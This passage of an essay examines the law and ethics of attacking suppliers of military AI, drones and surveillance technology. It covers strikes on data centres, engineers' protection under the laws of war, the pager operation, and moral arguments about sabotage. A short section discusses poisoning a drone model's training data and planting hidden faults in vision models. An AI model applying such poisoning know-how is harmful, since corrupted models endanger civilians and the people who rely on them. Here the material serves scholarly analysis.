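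If the Revolutionary Guard was right, the site could have been a lawful target. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* argues that a data centre is a military objective if armed forces use it to process intelligence, plan operations or run AI. Past use is not enough, so a centre where Calder trained the Plover's model before the war would qualify only if the army still relied on it or planned to use it again.

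However, nobody has shown publicly that any armed force used the three sites. American rules generally require cloud companies to keep the Pentagon's data in the United States or on Pentagon premises. Armed forces may still want to run AI near the fighting, because distance delays the results. An air force contractor told reporters that some "contractor and non-operational data" might have been affected. According to The Intercept (2026), it is unknown whether the strikes hindered American, Israeli or Gulf forces.

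When in doubt, an attacker must presume that a building is civilian. Vincent Boulanin, an arms researcher quoted by Euronews (2026), thinks the sites Iran struck were very likely purely civilian and the strikes therefore unlawful. Just Security considers the public evidence too thin for a firm conclusion. Boulanin's view fits that evidence better, though proof that Iran had good intelligence about military use of the sites could change this assessment.

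SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, argues that data centres should never be lawful targets. That would require changing the law, and an army could then protect its targeting software by running it beside civilian servers.

### Proportionality and precautions

Attackers must not strike a military objective if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Suppose an army rents two of the twenty halls in a data centre, and hospitals, banks and shops use the other eighteen. In the American and Israeli view, the whole building is a military objective, so an attacker need not count the loss of the civilian servers as civilian harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count that loss. Its view is more convincing, because the hospitals need their servers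 just as much after the army moves in.

The rule may leave out much of the civilian harm caused by the Gulf strikes. Amazon designs each region to keep running if one of its three zones fails, but the strikes disabled two in the Emirates and disrupted banks, payment firms and a delivery service. The damaged sites were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that customers also lost data permanently.

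Lawyers agree that inconvenience does not count as harm. A blocked bank account counts only if it foreseeably leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. Deaths after a hospital loses its records would also count if the attacker could have foreseen them. But lawyers disagree about whether data is an object. If it is not, then when an attack breaks a company's servers and destroys its only records, only the broken servers count as harm.

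If the army's software is also running elsewhere, destroying one site brings little advantage, so the attacker is allowed to cause less civilian harm. An attacker who can cut off the army's two halls through a computer intrusion should do that instead of bombing all twenty. Striking a drone factory at night would usually spare more workers.

The defending side must also keep its own military operations away from civilians where feasible. South Korea built a separate data centre for its defence data, and Amazon makes portable ones for the Pentagon. Armed forces that have to share a commercial data centre could at least avoid one that supports hospitals or banks.

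These limits also apply to tampering. A wartime enemy may deceive the other side's forces, so it could lawfully poison the Plover's training data to make the drone miss tanks. It could not lawfully make the drone identify a school as a barracks, because the foreseeable result would be an attack on children. It also could not lawfully put a destructive fault in a processor that hospital equipment uses too, unless it could confine the fault to military devices.

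### Engineers who update a weapon

Even if an enemy can lawfully bomb Calder's plant, it cannot lawfully target Calder's engineers. They are civilians, who lose their protection from direct attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. An enemy planning to bomb the plant must count the engineers' expected deaths as civilian harm, although some lawyers would give those deaths less weight because the engineers work at a known target.

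The most influential guide to that exception is the ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, published in 2009. It sets three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
- The act causes that harm directly, or is an integral part of a coordinated military operation that does.
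- The purpose of the act is to support one party to the conflict and harm another.

A wartime saboteur who burned Calder's plant for the enemy would probably meet all three criteria, but someone who merely refused to help the army would not meet the first.

The second condition matters most for engineers. Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* summarises it as harm caused "in one step". The ICRC treats designing, making and shipping weapons as part of the general war effort, so an engineer who trains the Plover's model before delivery keeps full protection. An engineer who sits with a drone unit during a raid and adjusts the model to identify the vehicles below is probably taking a direct part in hostilities, much like a civilian who passes on a target's position.

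The hard cases lie in between. Suppose the enemy repaints its tanks on Monday, and by Friday Calder's engineers have retrained the model and sent the new version to every Plover. On one view, the engineers have only improved the army's equipment, and any harm depends on soldiers' later decisions. On the other, the week's strikes would have failed without the engineers, so they are part of the operation even if their office is 1,000 kilometres away.

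The ICRC's test supports the first view for a general release and the second for a version made for one planned raid. That distinction is sensible, but it will be harder to apply if a company releases a new version every day that reflects the previous day's fighting.

The ICRC's guidance is not binding. Michael Schmitt's *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* describes the disputes behind it. Many of the experts consulted asked for their names to be removed, and the ICRC published the guidance as its own view. The United States rejects parts of it and instead weighs several factors, including how much an act contributes to an operation. This approach could expose more engineers to attack. Some of the ICRC's experts doubted that a scientist whose knowledge might decide a war should keep full protection, and cited the nuclear physicists of the Second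 World War.

Under the ICRC's approach, an engineer who took a direct part in hostilities would regain protection from attack afterwards. The enemy could not lawfully kill that engineer at home the following week, unless the work was so continuous that the engineer had in effect joined the armed forces.

### Was the pager operation lawful?

The strongest legal objection to Israel's exploding pagers is that the weapon itself was illegal. Article 7(2) of Amended Protocol II, a treaty on mines and booby-traps, bans booby-traps and similar devices that look like harmless portable objects and are "specifically designed and constructed to contain explosive material". The ban applies even if every victim is a fighter. Israel and Lebanon both belong to the treaty. Israel made a declaration that might limit how the treaty applies to its conflicts with armed groups, but Lucas Roorda argues in *Is it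 Cake?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) that the declaration has no legal effect.

Brian Finucane, a former US State Department lawyer, wrote in Just Security that there was a "strong basis" for concluding that Israel broke the ban. Israel had reportedly mass-produced explosive-laced batteries for thousands of pagers. Boothby had provisionally reached the same conclusion the day after the first explosions.

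Sari (2024), in *On Law, Cake and Booby-Traps*, argues for a narrower reading of article 7(2), in which it covers objects built as bombs from the start but not existing objects that someone later adapts. The treaty's general definition of a booby-trap includes the word "adapted", which article 7(2) leaves out, and a British negotiator recalled that the ban was not meant to cover existing items. The United States reads the article similarly. But Sari accepts that a purpose-built device can contain ready-made parts, and he does not claim that the pagers were merely adapted. If the reports of specially made batteries and pagers are right, his reading probably leads to the same result as Finucane's.

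The Israeli law professors Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany offer a different defence in Articles of War's *Well, it Depends* (2024), arguing that a pager bought for military communication is not a "harmless" object. They cite an early draft of the ban that exempted military equipment. This is weak support, because the final treaty omits the exemption and requires only that the object appear harmless. Laurie Blank of Emory University, quoted in Lincoln Daily News' *Did Middle East device attack violate international law?* (2024), thought the attack "most likely lawful" and suggested that it might not involve booby-traps if the pagers themselves were the target.

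The other main objection, which Amnesty International shares, is that the attack was indiscriminate because the attackers could not have known who had each device or who was nearby. Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Security Council in *Disrespect for international law is a matter of international peace and security* that anyone unable to assess the likely harm to civilians should not attack. The authorities had reportedly dismantled unexploded devices in universities, banks and hospitals.

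Cohen and Shany reply that Hezbollah bought only about 5,000 of the pagers for a force of some 30,000 fighters and 20,000 reservists, so it probably gave most of them to important military members. They compare a small share of civilian holders, perhaps 5 to 10 per cent, to the error rate of a missile. If 3,000 pagers exploded, that share would be 150 to 300 civilians. The comparison is imperfect because a missile that misses has malfunctioned, whereas the pagers would harm these civilians by working as designed.

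Just Security's *Israel’s Pager Operation* defends the attack on different grounds, arguing that each pager held too little explosive to put bystanders in much danger. It cites a video in which people standing close to an explosion appear unhurt. By its figures, about 3,000 explosions killed 12 civilians, or about one for every 250 explosions. Those 12 were about 40 per cent of the roughly 30 people killed. The paper's conclusion that few civilians were injured is less well supported because it relies partly on a lack of data.

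Whether the attack was indiscriminate or disproportionate depends on what the planners knew at the time. If they had reliable evidence that nearly all the holders were fighters, and had tested the explosive charges carefully, they would have a reasonable defence. The case against the operation is stronger under article 7(2), where neither point would help them.

### The United Nations norm on supply chains

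In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including those of China, Israel, Russia and the United States, agreed on 11 norms for how states should use information technology in peacetime. Under one norm, states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain, so that users can trust the products they buy, and should try to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". The UN General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by the experts' report.

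The norms are voluntary, so ignoring one is not in itself illegal, though the same act may violate another state's sovereignty. States can also evade the norms because "harmful" is undefined and the call to prevent hidden functions does not explicitly forbid states from installing them.

States have done more to protect their own supply chains than to refrain from attacking those of other countries. The rules for software suppliers that the United States adopted after the SolarWinds intrusion fit the first part of the norm, although Washington has since relaxed them. According to the American government, Russia ignored the norm at least twice, with NotPetya in 2017 and SolarWinds in 2020. The CIA still owned Crypto AG when the experts agreed on the norm and kept it until 2018, but it is not publicly known whether the company was still selling rigged machines.

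Israel could argue that a peacetime norm did not cover the pagers, because Israel was already fighting Hezbollah when the group ordered them in 2024. That argument is harder to make for the radios. Cohen and Shany write that Hezbollah may have begun using them as early as 2015, eight years before that round of fighting began.

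## Moral arguments for and against attacking suppliers

An attack can be lawful and still be wrong. Once a war begins, each side may lawfully bomb the other's drone factories, even if one side is fighting only to seize its neighbour's land. By contrast, people who hid runaway slaves in the United States broke the law, and few would now say they did wrong. Moral arguments about attacks on suppliers depend mostly on what the suppliers' workers are responsible for and how much harm an attack would prevent.

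### What arms workers are responsible for

Philosophers call a person "liable" to attack if they have lost their right not to be attacked because of something they did. Michael Walzer gave the best-known account of liability in war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argues that soldiers are liable because they are dangerous, and that workers in a tank factory contribute to that danger because they make what soldiers need to fight. He excludes workers in a food plant because soldiers have to eat whether or not there is a war. In his view, an enemy may attack tank workers when military necessity requires it, but only in the factory and never at home. This is harsher than the law, which treats the workers as civilians.

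An army needs food as well as weapons to fight, and Cécile Fabre (2009), in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, rejects the idea that the two differ in kind. She thinks a civilian's liability depends on how responsible that person is for an unjust threat, whatever they make, and that each person's own contribution has to pass a threshold. In her view, tightening screws on a tank engine or designing a tiny part of a gun falls below it. Taking charge of a factory's sales contracts with the army might pass it, as might driving a truckload of munitions or protective clothing to the troops.

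Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, object that Fabre offers no way to measure a contribution. They propose one. If two events together caused an outcome, the share of the first is:

chance of the outcome given the first event ÷ (chance given the first event + chance given the second event)

Suppose an unjust attack with Plovers needs a general's order and a retrained model, which one of Calder's engineers supplies. If she retrains the model, the attack has a 30 per cent chance of going ahead. If the general gives the order, the chance is 95 per cent, because a dozen colleagues could retrain the model instead. Her share is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.95), or 24 per cent. Now suppose nobody else could retrain the model and she was unlikely to, so the general's order alone gives only a 10 per cent chance. Her share rises to 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 75 per cent, although her work is the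 same.

A worker's contribution therefore depends on facts the worker may not know, such as whether a replacement was available. Beebee and Kaiserman conclude that the measure can't separate whole occupations, not even screw-tighteners from munitions drivers. The nine employees of Tarn Mounts may contribute more to the Plover than most of Calder's staff, since nobody else makes the mount, yet some of them may never have heard of the drone. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, questions whether one cause can contribute more than another. If she is right, a worker with a minor job can't plead that the contribution was small and needs another excuse, such as ignorance.

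Jeff McMahan's theory gives more weight to what a person knew, and it drops Walzer's assumption that the same rule holds for both sides. In *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, McMahan (2011) argues that a person is liable if they are morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm. An engineer who arms a country against an invader is not liable, while one who arms the invader may be. Liability also depends on whether the engineer could foresee the harm, whether they have an excuse, whether someone else is more responsible, and how much an attack on them would reduce the danger.

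The last condition rules out many attacks on AI workers. Attacking someone who labelled images for the Plover last year would not undo the effect of those labels on the model, but an engineer who will send an update next week still adds to the threat. Bazargan (2017), in *Noncombatant Immunity and War-Profiteering*, accepts that scientists and engineers who could recognise that they were serving an unjust war would be liable to be killed, but only if killing them was necessary to protect innocent people. Killing them would seldom be necessary if an attacker could destroy the computers instead or if a colleague could take over their work.

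The table applies the three approaches to people who work for a country that is fighting an unjust war.

| Worker | Judged by what they make | Judged by size of contribution | Judged by responsibility for the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who retrains the Plover's model each week | Liable while at work | Possibly liable, if hard to replace | Possibly liable, if the injustice was plain and nothing milder would work |
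| Labeller who marks vehicles for an unnamed customer | Unclear, because the same pictures could train a traffic counter | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not, because the use was unforeseeable |
| Maker of a chip for phones and drones | Probably not, because civilians need the same chip | Rarely, because other chips would usually do | Rarely, unless the firm knows who is buying |

McMahan argues that taxpayers are not liable for an unjust war because their taxes also pay for many good things, and the chip maker has much the same defence. The defence weakens if the firm designs a special version for Calder, or keeps selling to a dealer after learning that the dealer is supplying an aggressor, because it would then be contributing recklessly or on purpose.

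Seth Lazar, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, thinks any theory of this kind faces a dilemma. In modern industrial countries, as much as a quarter of the population works in war-related industries. If a little responsibility is enough for liability, huge numbers of civilians become targets. If liability requires a lot of responsibility, many soldiers are not liable either, since plenty of them never fire a shot, and hardly any war could be fought justly. McMahan replies that a soldier who enters a war zone armed and ready to kill endangers innocent people far more than a civilian does. He compares the soldier to a driver who means to run someone over, and civilians to ordinary drivers, even reckless ones. The comparison is fair for the labeller but much less convincing for an engineer whose weekly updates an army relies on.

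The philosopher Igor Primoratz has argued that citizens of a democracy who actively support its unjust war are legitimate targets. Sparrow (2005) points out in *Hands Up Who Wants to Die?* that, on this view, a terrorist who bombed a meeting of such citizens would not be attacking the innocent, and could treat any other deaths there as a side effect. This practical danger is a good reason for the law to protect all engineers, even if a few of them are morally liable.

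Primoratz also thought that people who merely fail to oppose an unjust war keep their right to life but may lose protection for their property. A smaller harm needs less justification, so wrecking a machine is far easier to defend than hurting the person who runs it. Most defences of sabotage by citizens start from this distinction.

### Sabotage by citizens

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls described civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. Acting openly and accepting arrest shows the majority that the protesters are sincere and still respect the legal system. Rawls also required that the injustice be serious and clear, and that ordinary political appeals have failed. Someone who blocks Calder's gate and waits for the police could meet these conditions, but a masked raider or a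 labeller who secretly marks pictures wrongly could not.

Rawls's account of civil disobedience was meant for nearly just societies, and he didn't claim that all other kinds of lawbreaking are wrong. Candice Delmas defends some of them in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). Resistance sometimes has to be secret to work, as it did for people who hid runaway slaves. Delmas argues that the reasons philosophers give for obeying the law, such as fairness and the duty to help people in danger, can also oblige us to break it when it serves injustice. She still expects resisters to respect other people's lives and safety.

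Her argument shows that secrecy alone doesn't make disobedience wrong, but it is hard to extend to sabotage at a drone factory. A family that hides a fugitive can see that the fugitive is safe that night, while smashing a drone protects a stranger only if the army has no other drone to send.

The Swedish writer Andreas Malm goes further in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021). He argues that fossil fuel emissions kill people, that decades of peaceful protest have not stopped companies from building new pipelines, and that activists should therefore destroy the industry's equipment. He accepts that damaging property is a form of violence but considers it far less serious than hurting a person. He also thinks militants help moderates, because governments would rather deal with the moderates. An opponent of the arms trade could make most of the same arguments about drones.

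Whether militancy helps a cause is uncertain. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 per cent of the non-violent ones succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. But these were campaigns to overthrow governments, end occupations or break away from a state, and the violent ones were mostly armed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about activists who break machines and try not to hurt anyone.

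Sabotage aimed only at machines can still injure people, because someone is usually guarding the equipment. The Filton raiders went to destroy drones, and a police sergeant suffered a fractured spine. Activists can choose an hour when a building should be empty, but they can't control who turns up or be sure how their own members will behave when someone does.

Another objection is that elected governments decide which arms exports to allow, and saboteurs override that decision. Malm's supporters could answer that the people being bombed had no vote in it, which is true and weakens any claim that the majority has settled the matter fairly. But those people did not appoint the saboteurs either. The activists who damaged vehicles in Belgium acted for Palestinians and, if the company's account is right, deprived Ukrainians of equipment without giving them a say.

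People with the opposite cause can use the same argument. In 2023 opponents of London's charge on polluting cars cut down or disabled hundreds of the cameras that enforce it. They could also say that the authorities had ignored peaceful objections and that they damaged only property. On the moral question, Malm can correctly reply that they were wrong about the charge and that misusing a principle doesn't make it unsound, just as self-defence remains a valid plea even though a murderer can wrongly claim it.

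Judging sabotage by its cause doesn't help a legislator, who has to write one rule for everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument about the laws of war. Nearly everyone who fights believes in their own cause, so both sides would use any extra permission meant for the just side. A law that excused sabotage by sincere people would cover those who damage cameras as well as those who damage pipelines. This is a strong case for punishing both, though it doesn't prove that every such act is wrong.

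Campaigns that press landlords and insurers to drop an arms firm may also be harder to justify than attacks on the weapons themselves. McMahan (2012), in *Individual Liability in War*, distinguishes harming someone to remove a threat they pose from harming them to influence others. He thinks the second needs a stronger justification, and suggests that the victim may have to be culpable and not merely responsible. He is discussing killing, but the distinction carries over to lesser harms. Destroying a drone removes a weapon, whereas smashing a landlord's windows works only if it frightens that landlord or others into refusing the firm.

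### When an attack might be the lesser evil

It can be permissible to harm people who have done nothing to lose their rights. Victor Tadros, a legal philosopher, treats killing liable people as only one kind of permitted killing. In a lesser-evil case, the victim keeps the right not to be harmed, but something more important outweighs it. For example, a firefighter may break down an innocent neighbour's door to reach a burning house, but the neighbour can still reasonably ask someone to pay for the door.

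The distinction matters for a factory's guards and cleaners, most of whom are not liable for anything. McMahan does not rule out a right to fight back against an attacker whose only justification is that the attack is the lesser evil. If there is such a right, a guard at Calder would be entitled to resist a raider even if the raider's cause was good.

An attack on a supplier has to meet four conditions to be the lesser evil:

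- The harm it aims to prevent is grave and likely.
- The attack has a real chance of preventing that harm.
- No milder option would do as well.
- The damage and danger are small compared with the harm prevented.

An attacker has to judge all this in advance, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends weighing each possible result by its probability. Suppose an air force is about to kill ten civilians unlawfully with drones, and activists plan to destroy a shipment of drones at the factory. They are 70 per cent sure that the shipment is for that air force. The air force has other drones, so even if the shipment is for them, destroying it would have only a 10 per cent chance of saving the ten civilians. The expected number of lives saved is 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.7.

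If the activists are wrong, the drones are going to a country that would use them to protect ten of its own civilians. With the same 10 per cent chance that the loss matters, sabotage would cause 0.3 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.3 deaths on average. A 2 per cent chance of killing a guard adds 0.02 deaths, leaving a net gain of 0.38 lives. The table shows how the result changes with two of the invented numbers.

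| Case | Chance the target is right | Chance the loss matters | Average lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raid above | 70% | 10% | 0.38 |
| Nobody else can supply the drones | 70% | 50% | 1.98 |
| Others replace them at once | 70% | 0% | −0.02 |
| The activists have probably misread the order book | 45% | 10% | −0.12 |

A raid on a supplier's factory endangers a guard and achieves nothing if other factories replace the lost output. It also does more harm than good, even if the guard is unhurt, when the activists are more likely to be wrong than right.

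A positive number is not enough to justify a raid. A court order that stopped the air force from getting or using any drones would save all ten people, so a lawsuit with a better than 4 per cent chance of winning one in time would be expected to save more lives than the raid in the first row. Activists could sue and raid as well, but then only the additional lives saved by the raid would count in its favour, and the raid might reduce sympathy for the lawsuit. Most philosophers would also give more weight to a death that someone causes than to one they fail to prevent. The estimates may also be biased, because they come from people who have already decided that the factory is guilty.

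Suppliers that nobody can replace come closest to meeting the second condition. But they are often small firms deep in the supply chain, whose staff know least about the final product and whose customers are hardest for an outsider to trace. A state at war usually knows more about its targets than a protest group that relies on company websites and newspaper reports. Given what the Allies knew in 1943, the Norwegian commando raid on the heavy water plant probably met all four conditions.

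### Tampering in secret

Supporters of covert tampering argue that it can spare people whom a bomb would kill. If Calder were arming an aggressor, altering the Plover so that it wouldn't take off would hurt nobody directly, while an air raid on the plant might kill the night shift and the people next door.

The moral case depends heavily on the kind of fault. A drone that won't start deceives nobody, but one that misses tanks while appearing to work can lead infantry to their deaths. Walzer regards soldiers as legitimate targets and deceiving them as an ordinary part of war. For McMahan, the deception wrongs soldiers who are fighting for a just cause. Both would condemn a fault that made the drone report a bus as an armoured vehicle. The passengers would die, and the soldiers who fired would have to live with having been tricked into killing them.

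Tampering also uses the supplier's own staff to carry out the attack, whereas a bombing endangers them without using them. Calder's inspectors would certify the altered drones in good faith, and the army might later accuse them of treason, much as Iran arrested Crypto AG's unwitting salesman.

A saboteur cannot control where a sabotaged product goes. An army may give old drones to a rescue service, and a dealer may resell them. If the fault is in a public vision model, farmers, hospitals and the saboteur's own allies may be using it too. A hidden fault may also cause harm for much longer than a bomb, even after the war ends.

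Attacking suppliers also does wider harm by weakening trust in software updates, which people install because they assume that the maker means well. If states hide attacks in updates, a cautious hospital will wait before installing them, and criminals will use the delay to exploit flaws that the updates would have fixed. Each operation does only a little of this damage, so the officials who approve it can easily overlook the damage, but it accumulates and harms people with no part in the conflict.

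A defender of tampering can fairly reply that much military equipment has no civilian buyers. Few hospitals would trust their suppliers less if a state rigged a missile's guidance system. Tampering with purpose-built weapons is therefore easier to justify than tampering with a common chip or a popular dataset. But this argument applies to little military AI, since even the Plover runs on a commercial processor and a model that anyone can download.

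Secrecy also protects the saboteur from criticism. People can argue with a protester who signs her name, and voters can punish a government that bombs the wrong factory. But Swiss members of parliament reported on Crypto AG only fifty years after the CIA and the BND had bought it. Governments can reduce this problem by secretly consulting a few legislators or judges before an operation. Nobody checks the plan of a lone employee who corrupts a dataset, and the employee may have misunderstood what the data is for.

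### Surveillance technology

Most of these arguments assume a weapon that may kill foreigners. A face recognition system more often harms the people of the state that buys it. They may lose their privacy or the confidence to attend a meeting, and some lose their liberty. These harms are serious but would seldom justify endangering anyone's life. Theories about who is liable to be killed in war therefore offer almost no support for attacking a camera company's staff.

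The case for disobedience is in one respect stronger against surveillance than against arms exports. Rawls expected citizens to try ordinary politics first, which assumes that they can organise without fear. If the police can identify everyone who attends an opposition meeting, surveillance makes it harder to campaign lawfully against it. Citizens who disable cameras under a dictatorship are defending their own rights against a government they never chose, so the argument that they should respect democratic authority has no force there, though it has considerable force in a democracy with working courts.

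Saboteurs may also attack the wrong target. In August 2019 protesters in Hong Kong sawed down "smart" lampposts because they feared that the lampposts would recognise faces. The government said that the lampposts only collected data such as traffic and weather readings. The protesters had reasons to distrust that assurance, but they were guessing. One of the suppliers, TickTack Technology, left the project after people published personal details of its staff and their families, who had little if anything to do with policing.

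Breaking cameras is also a poor way to protect privacy. The police keep the watch list and the stored pictures, and can soon replace the cameras. Until then, they may lose footage that would have helped them find a missing child. Corrupting the database is worse, because a false match can put an innocent person in a cell, and such errors would harm the same people the sabotage is supposed to protect.

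A supplier may still owe something to the people in its database. Bazargan argues that war profiteers who trade in resources taken from civilians by force have a duty to return them, or their value, even if they did nothing to contribute to the war. He reaches much harsher conclusions about profiteers who refuse, but the duty itself is easy to accept. It would plausibly apply to a company that bought face pictures taken from civilians at gunpoint. The company can't usefully return the pictures, but it can delete them and any models trained on them, and a court could order it to.

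### Milder means

Because a lesser-evil argument fails if something less harmful would work, a would-be saboteur has to consider the alternatives seriously.

| Means | Who else may suffer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to do the work | Colleagues, if the firm loses the contract | Someone else often does it |
| Whistleblowing | Soldiers or informants, if the leak is careless | The whistleblower may go to prison, and the public may not care |
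| Boycott | Staff in unrelated parts of the company | Little effect on firms that sell only to governments |
| Litigation | Few people | Slow, and judges often defer to ministers |

Refusing to work is the easiest form of opposition to justify, because people are generally free to withhold their own labour and doing so damages nothing. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google chose not to renew its contract. The Pentagon continued with other companies, so the employees had ended their own part in the work but not the work itself. Sabotaging a factory has the same limit if other factories can replace it.

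Workers with a mortgage and few other employers nearby have less freedom to refuse the work. Jewish Currents' *The Problem of the Unionized War Machine* describes the tension between unions' duty to protect their members' jobs and some activists' wish to stop arms production. It suggests a "just transition", in which weapons plants switch to socially useful products and keep their staff. Workers at the British company Lucas Aerospace drew up such a plan in 1976, proposing about 150 products, but management rejected it. Conversion also depends on finding buyers for the new products.

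Whistleblowing is easier to correct than sabotage when the person acting is mistaken. If a labeller tells a journalist that the pictures she labels are training a weapon, and she has misunderstood, the company can say so before anything is damaged. Whistleblowing works best when the supplier still controls the product. In August 2025 the Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The next month Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some services. By then the unit had reportedly begun to move the data elsewhere, so the effect on the people it had recorded may have been small.

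A boycott can't affect Calder, because its main customer is an army. It could affect the company that makes Calder's processor, which sells mostly to phone makers and cares what their customers think. Pension funds can also sell their shares in that company. A boycott leaves the company free to decide whether to keep supplying Calder, provided that the campaigners don't threaten its staff, as some campaigners did in Hong Kong.

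Litigation has a mixed record. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watch list. The force later resumed its use under new rules. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court gave the government seven days to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel. The Dutch Supreme Court held in October 2025 that the decision belonged to the government, but told it to reassess the licence. The High Court in London rejected a similar challenge in June 2025.

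People who have tried strikes, leaks and lawsuits and failed can fairly say they have looked for a milder way, but their failure does not make sabotage more likely to work. A government that keeps buying a weapon despite such opposition wants it badly and will probably pay to replace whatever saboteurs break.
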